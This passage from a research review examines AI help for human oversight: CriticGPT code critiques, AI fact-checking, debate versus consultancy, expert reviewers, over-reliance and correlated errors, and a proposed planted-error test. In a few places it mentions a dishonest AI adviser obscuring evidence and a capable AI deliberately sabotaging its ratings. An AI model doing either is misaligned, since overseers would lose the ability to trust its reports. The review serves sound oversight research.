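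3. A reward model learns to predict her ratings, and training pushes CriticGPT towards critiques that it rates highly.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. On other programs, which ChatGPT had written and in which people had found bugs, contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone. Their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, but they contained fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. CriticGPT therefore covered more than unassisted contractors did, and contractors improved on its critiques mainly by deleting false alarms.

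Contractors who compared critiques without knowing who wrote them preferred CriticGPT's to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors. This figure reflects opinions of the critiques themselves, and reviewers who had to work with them might have felt differently. Reviewers who received a draft critique often kept or deleted its comments but less often added their own. The drafts may have been nearly complete, or a pre-filled form may have discouraged reviewers from looking further.

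McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When it flagged a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The difference overstates how much critiques help a reviewer, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. A persuasive critique could also have lowered the rating of a sound answer.

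### Checking facts

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested several kinds of help with fact-checking, a task that raters already find hard. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users. Specially trained raters had judged whether each sentence was accurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed.

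The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using human verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested nine kinds of help on separate groups of raters. The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the same 280 sentences for four of these kinds of help.

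| Help | Accuracy | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | | |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | Better | No clear effect |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | Better | Worse |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear effect | No clear effect |

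Raters' overall accuracy improved significantly only when they saw quotations they could check, without a verdict. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were the most accurate when the AI was right, at 86%, but they also followed it when it was wrong.

The combined system reached 91.3% with majority votes from raters who saw the quotations. It beat both the people and the AI, which is complementarity, but it relied on giving people only the sentences the AI was unsure about. On the full set, assisted people never did better than the AI alone. Practice may also explain part of the gain. In a later round with more experienced raters, the combined system reached 90.3% when raters had no help, and quotations brought no significant improvement. Showing raters the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, reduced accuracy on the difficult sentences in this round from 74.1%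 to 70.0%. Raters also scored the help as "not at all", "somewhat" or "extremely" helpful, but Jain and colleagues don't report these scores, so nobody can compare them with the measured effects.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, extended this work to 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people. Panels of three unassisted people were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time.

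One kind of help showed raters three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The other used Gemini to split the question into smaller ones and fill in its high-confidence answers. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's. But on questions that Sonnet alone got wrong, raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with that help, and on those that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Raters did better on the questions the models got right. Those who received the filled-in answers were also more confident. On detailed unsafe plans, where a missed error matters most, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's.

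Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish cause and effect. Still, over-reliance would produce this pattern, and an average score would have hidden it. The researchers also tried 260 ways of choosing between the human and AI answers after the fact. On average, these did 0.3 percentage points worse than the better of the two sources.

### Debates between two advisers

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The judge doesn't have to find every flaw herself, because each debater has a reason to point out flaws in the other's argument. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

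Michael and colleagues tested this with questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story but the judge couldn't, which created a gap in knowledge on questions with known answers. A debate ran as follows:

1. The judge read the question and two possible answers, and gave a probability for each.
2. The debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. They could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine.
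3. The debaters took turns to reply, and the judge could ask questions and revise her probabilities. After each round she either gave her final answer or asked for another round.

Her score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p was her final probability for the correct answer and t the number of times she had extended the debate. If p was 80%, another round improved her score only by raising p to at least 83%. The penalty for each extension represented the limited time real overseers have.

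For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who defended the wrong answer half the time. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy. With people as advisers, most of them competitive debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. With GPT-4 as the adviser, there was no difference. Judges filled in a feedback form after each debate, which helped the researchers analyse the mistakes. In 33% of them, the judge had stopped too early.

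Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results with AI debaters. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive one. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. Their score after a debate almost matched the 89% or so that people who read the whole story had scored in earlier research. A language model that could read the story scored higher still, at about 92%, on a larger set of questions. But that model was trying to answer correctly, and debate is meant for cases where the overseer can't assume this.

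More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, though. A judge who always agrees with the consultant scores 50%, whereas one who always agrees with an ordinary assistant that is right 90% of the time would score 90%, slightly better than debate. *Confirmation bias* notes that Sudhir and colleagues have also criticised consultancy as a benchmark. Debate's advantage over consultancy is therefore evidence that it protects against a dishonest adviser, but little evidence that it beats ordinary help.

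Later experiments used real-world questions on which judges already had opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views of COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. When judges started with the right answer and a consultant argued against it, only 49% kept it. AI judges scored 69.8% after debates, or 78.5% when the prompt gave them a human background and beliefs, so the assisted people did not clearly outperform the AI judges.

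Judges' confidence did not reliably show whether they had been helped. Among judges with mainstream views who stayed wrong, confidence rose about twice as much after a consultancy as after a debate.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments before 507 people, split between five conditions. After a debate, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy brought no improvement. The judges started below 50% partly because the researchers had recruited about half of them for their mistaken beliefs. More than half of the gain therefore only brought them up to the level of guessing, and with about a hundred judges per condition, 57.6% is not clearly above that level. Combining several judges' answers, giving more weight to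 confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

Weaker AI judges gained less consistently from the debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. People had more to learn from the help, but their score after debate was still far below Sonnet's 78.9%.

### Experts as judges

Most of these judges were not experts in what they judged, but two studies from 2026 recruited people with relevant knowledge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms of papers from *Nature* and related journals. A criticism passed if it was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. Of GPT-5.2's criticisms, 60.0% passed, compared with 48.2% of those from the best-rated human reviewer of each paper.

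About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised points that no human reviewer had made, so an author or editor with only human reviews would often learn something from them. However, the scientists' comments revealed recurring weaknesses in the AI reviewers, which lacked knowledge of methods in particular subfields, lost track of material in long files and exaggerated minor problems. A specialist can discard the flawed criticisms that result, but an overseer from another field may not recognise them. Kim and colleagues compared human and AI reviews but did not test reviewers who used AI, so they could not measure how much AI adds to what a human finds alone.

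Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) did give experts AI help in *EduPanel*. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, using a five-point scale. They then saw an AI's ratings and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own ratings. The experts' average rating error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, although a second look without AI might have helped too.

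Whether the assisted experts beat the AI depends on the standard. Against the reference ratings, the AI's average error was 0.55, but the person who set those ratings had read the AI's comments. Against the experts' own consensus, the AI's error was 0.85 and the assisted experts' was 0.68, though this standard favours the experts.

The researchers had also changed some of the AI's ratings by at least two points without telling the experts. The experts disagreed with 44% of these 26 planted errors, and with 10% of the ratings that were about right. They disagreed with 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors. Yet they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI's was wrong, and 17% where it was right.

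One video placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI detected the error, but all twelve experts had accepted the explanation, and one commented on lacking the knowledge to judge it. The AI's output could therefore have added to every expert's own judgment.

### How oversight differs from other expert decisions

AI help with oversight can fail in the same ways as other decision aids, for example when a critique arrives after the overseer has approved the code. The main difference is that a doctor who has seen the patient may have information a sepsis alarm lacks, while an AI critic of unfamiliar code may have far more relevant knowledge than the reviewer. If an overseer is right that such help added nothing, a lack of incremental signal is therefore less likely to be the reason. The greater danger is over-reliance, a kind of faulty combination in which she gives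 the AI too much weight. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it, which could remove the benefit of having a human there. Such a rater may also be very satisfied with the help.

Feedback is also scarcer. A forecaster eventually learns who won the election, but a research plan that was never carried out has no outcome, and a bug that a reviewer misses may stay hidden for years. The experiments solve this by using questions with known answers. Jain and colleagues expect such answers to become harder to obtain as AI improves, because experts will no longer be able to supply them. Overseers may then have no outcome against which to check their impression that AI help was useful or added nothing. Their self-reports can't replace this check, because self-reports were unreliable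 even where outcomes existed.

### When the helper makes the same mistakes

The helper may also make the same errors as the model it checks. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. A helper flags 70 of the wrong answers and 90 of the 900 correct ones. Of the 840 answers it doesn't flag, 30 are wrong, so an overseer can expect an error rate of 3.6% among them.

Now suppose that half of the errors come from misconceptions that the helper shares. It catches only 10 of those 50 errors and 35 of the other 50, which leaves 55 errors among the 865 unflagged answers, or 6.4%. An overseer who treats the absence of a flag as independent confirmation will be too trusting, as the radiologists were when they counted the same shadow twice.

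*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures how much models' mistakes overlap. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions because both are right, so the measure adjusts for the agreement expected by chance. Mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A more capable AI helper may therefore catch more errors overall but be a less independent check.

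Two of the studies already described found similar overlap. In Shi and colleagues' data, the correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. In Kim and colleagues' study, pairs of AI reviewers raised the same points 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. An editor who adds a second AI reviewer may get many of the same points again.

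Debate offers partial protection. Even if both debaters are copies of a model that gets the answer wrong on its own, one of them has to defend the true answer when it is among the choices. But that debater can't supply evidence the model doesn't have, and in an open-ended task both copies might fail to propose the true answer.

### Less of the decision for people, or better help

Some people conclude from these results that human judges should have less say in the final decision. The best argument for this is that AI alone often does better, and human involvement takes time without reliably correcting the AI's mistakes. In the most accurate system in Jain and colleagues' experiment, the AI decided about 85% of the cases. People in Shi and colleagues' study often knew when the AI was wrong, but no method reliably identified those cases, and AI help made people less likely to correct the AI.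 Developers can also automate the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses debate to help weaker AI models assign training rewards to stronger ones.

The main objection is that accuracy on questions with known answers is the wrong standard for a safeguard. If the judge shares the overseen model's mistakes, the two will agree on exactly the errors that matter, and no accuracy figure will reveal it. Weak AI judges may also fail when the overseen system is much stronger than they are. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites research on four oversight games in which debate worked best for a given gap in strength, but every method succeeded less often as that gap grew. Adding more AI judges does not necessarily help. When Carro and colleagues had three copies of one model reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Jain and colleagues add that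 a capable AI might deliberately sabotage its ratings, and that people would still have to say what they value.

The opposite conclusion is that developers should redesign the help around human judges. One argument for it is that the form of help made a large difference even when the underlying AI was the same. Quotations improved fact-checking without causing over-reliance, which a full explanation with a verdict did not do.

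Experiments outside AI oversight had similar results. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), help with citations raised the accuracy of people reviewing court filings by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time by more than a quarter. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people had to choose which law a piece of online content broke. When the AI was wrong, the odds of a correct choice were about 11 times as high with help designed for weighing the options as with a recommendation and explanation. If 30% of people would have chosen correctly with the recommendation and explanation, about 82% would have done so with help designed for weighing the options.

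Such gains may not last. Quotations stopped helping DeepMind's raters once they had practised, and the next generation of models may produce work that people can't understand from any set of quotations. The AI helper also chooses which evidence to show. In Michael and colleagues' consultancies, 52% of judges' errors occurred because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence, and a dishonest AI could do the same without stating a verdict.

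*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) offers a way to specify what redesigned help must achieve. It treats the human as a verifier who may carry out a check incorrectly, so its guarantees depend on how often the check passes a false claim and how often people make a mistake carrying it out. If these rates are 5% and 10%, at most 15% of false claims get through one check. A second, fully independent check would lower the limit to about 2%, but a person who misunderstands the subject will probably make the same mistake twice.

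For now, the evidence favours dividing the work between AI and people over giving all of it to either. AI can decide the cases where tests have shown its confidence to be reliable, and people can decide the rest, using evidence from the AI rather than its verdicts. Someone should also check a random sample of the cases the AI decides, because otherwise nobody will see its confident errors. This division is only as good as the tests of the AI's confidence, which require cases with known answers.

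### A test with planted errors

Researchers can create such cases by planting errors, as McAleese and colleagues did in code and Dong and colleagues did in ratings. A fuller version could show why help seems to add nothing. Researchers would take AI outputs that experts had checked thoroughly, insert known errors into some, and leave the rest unchanged to measure false alarms. Each judge would record a verdict and a probability before seeing any help. The researchers would then randomly assign her a second look without help, an AI critique, or the same critique under a human colleague's name. They would also insert false statements into some critiques.

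| Explanation | What the researchers would see |
|---|---|
| No incremental signal | The critique seldom mentions errors that judges miss on their own, or flags correct passages just as often |
| Poor integration | The critique names the error, but judges open it late or not at all, and catch more errors when the software shows it earlier |
| Distrust | Judges read the critique and reject it, but accept the same text more often under a colleague's name |
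| Faulty combination | Judges accept false criticisms, or overlook errors that the critique omits more often than unassisted judges do |
| Measurement failure | Judges catch more or fewer errors with help, but their questionnaires or average scores don't show it |

Suppose the researchers plant 100 errors. Unassisted judges catch 50, and the AI catches 65, including 30 that the judges miss. With the AI's help, judges catch 60 of the 65 errors it caught and 5 of the 35 it missed. Their total is 65, which is 15 more than they caught alone. But unassisted judges caught 15 of the errors that the AI missed, so the assisted judges lost 10 of those. If they had still caught all 15, their total would have been 75. The loss can't be seen from the overall total, and a judge who felt well supported would have no reason to suspect it.

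Such a test is hard to run. Dong and colleagues discarded 8 of their 34 planted errors because the right answer was unclear or couldn't be verified from the video. Judges also look harder when they expect many errors, so the test needs a realistic error rate. If that rate is 2%, planting 100 errors takes 5,000 outputs.

Planted errors may also be too easy for the helper. People insert bugs based on their own ideas about what goes wrong, so the helper is less likely to share the misconception behind them. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their inserted bugs were quite different from natural ones. Researchers should therefore add mistakes that the overseen model made itself and that people discovered later, for example when the code failed in use, although this still leaves out mistakes that nobody has found yet.
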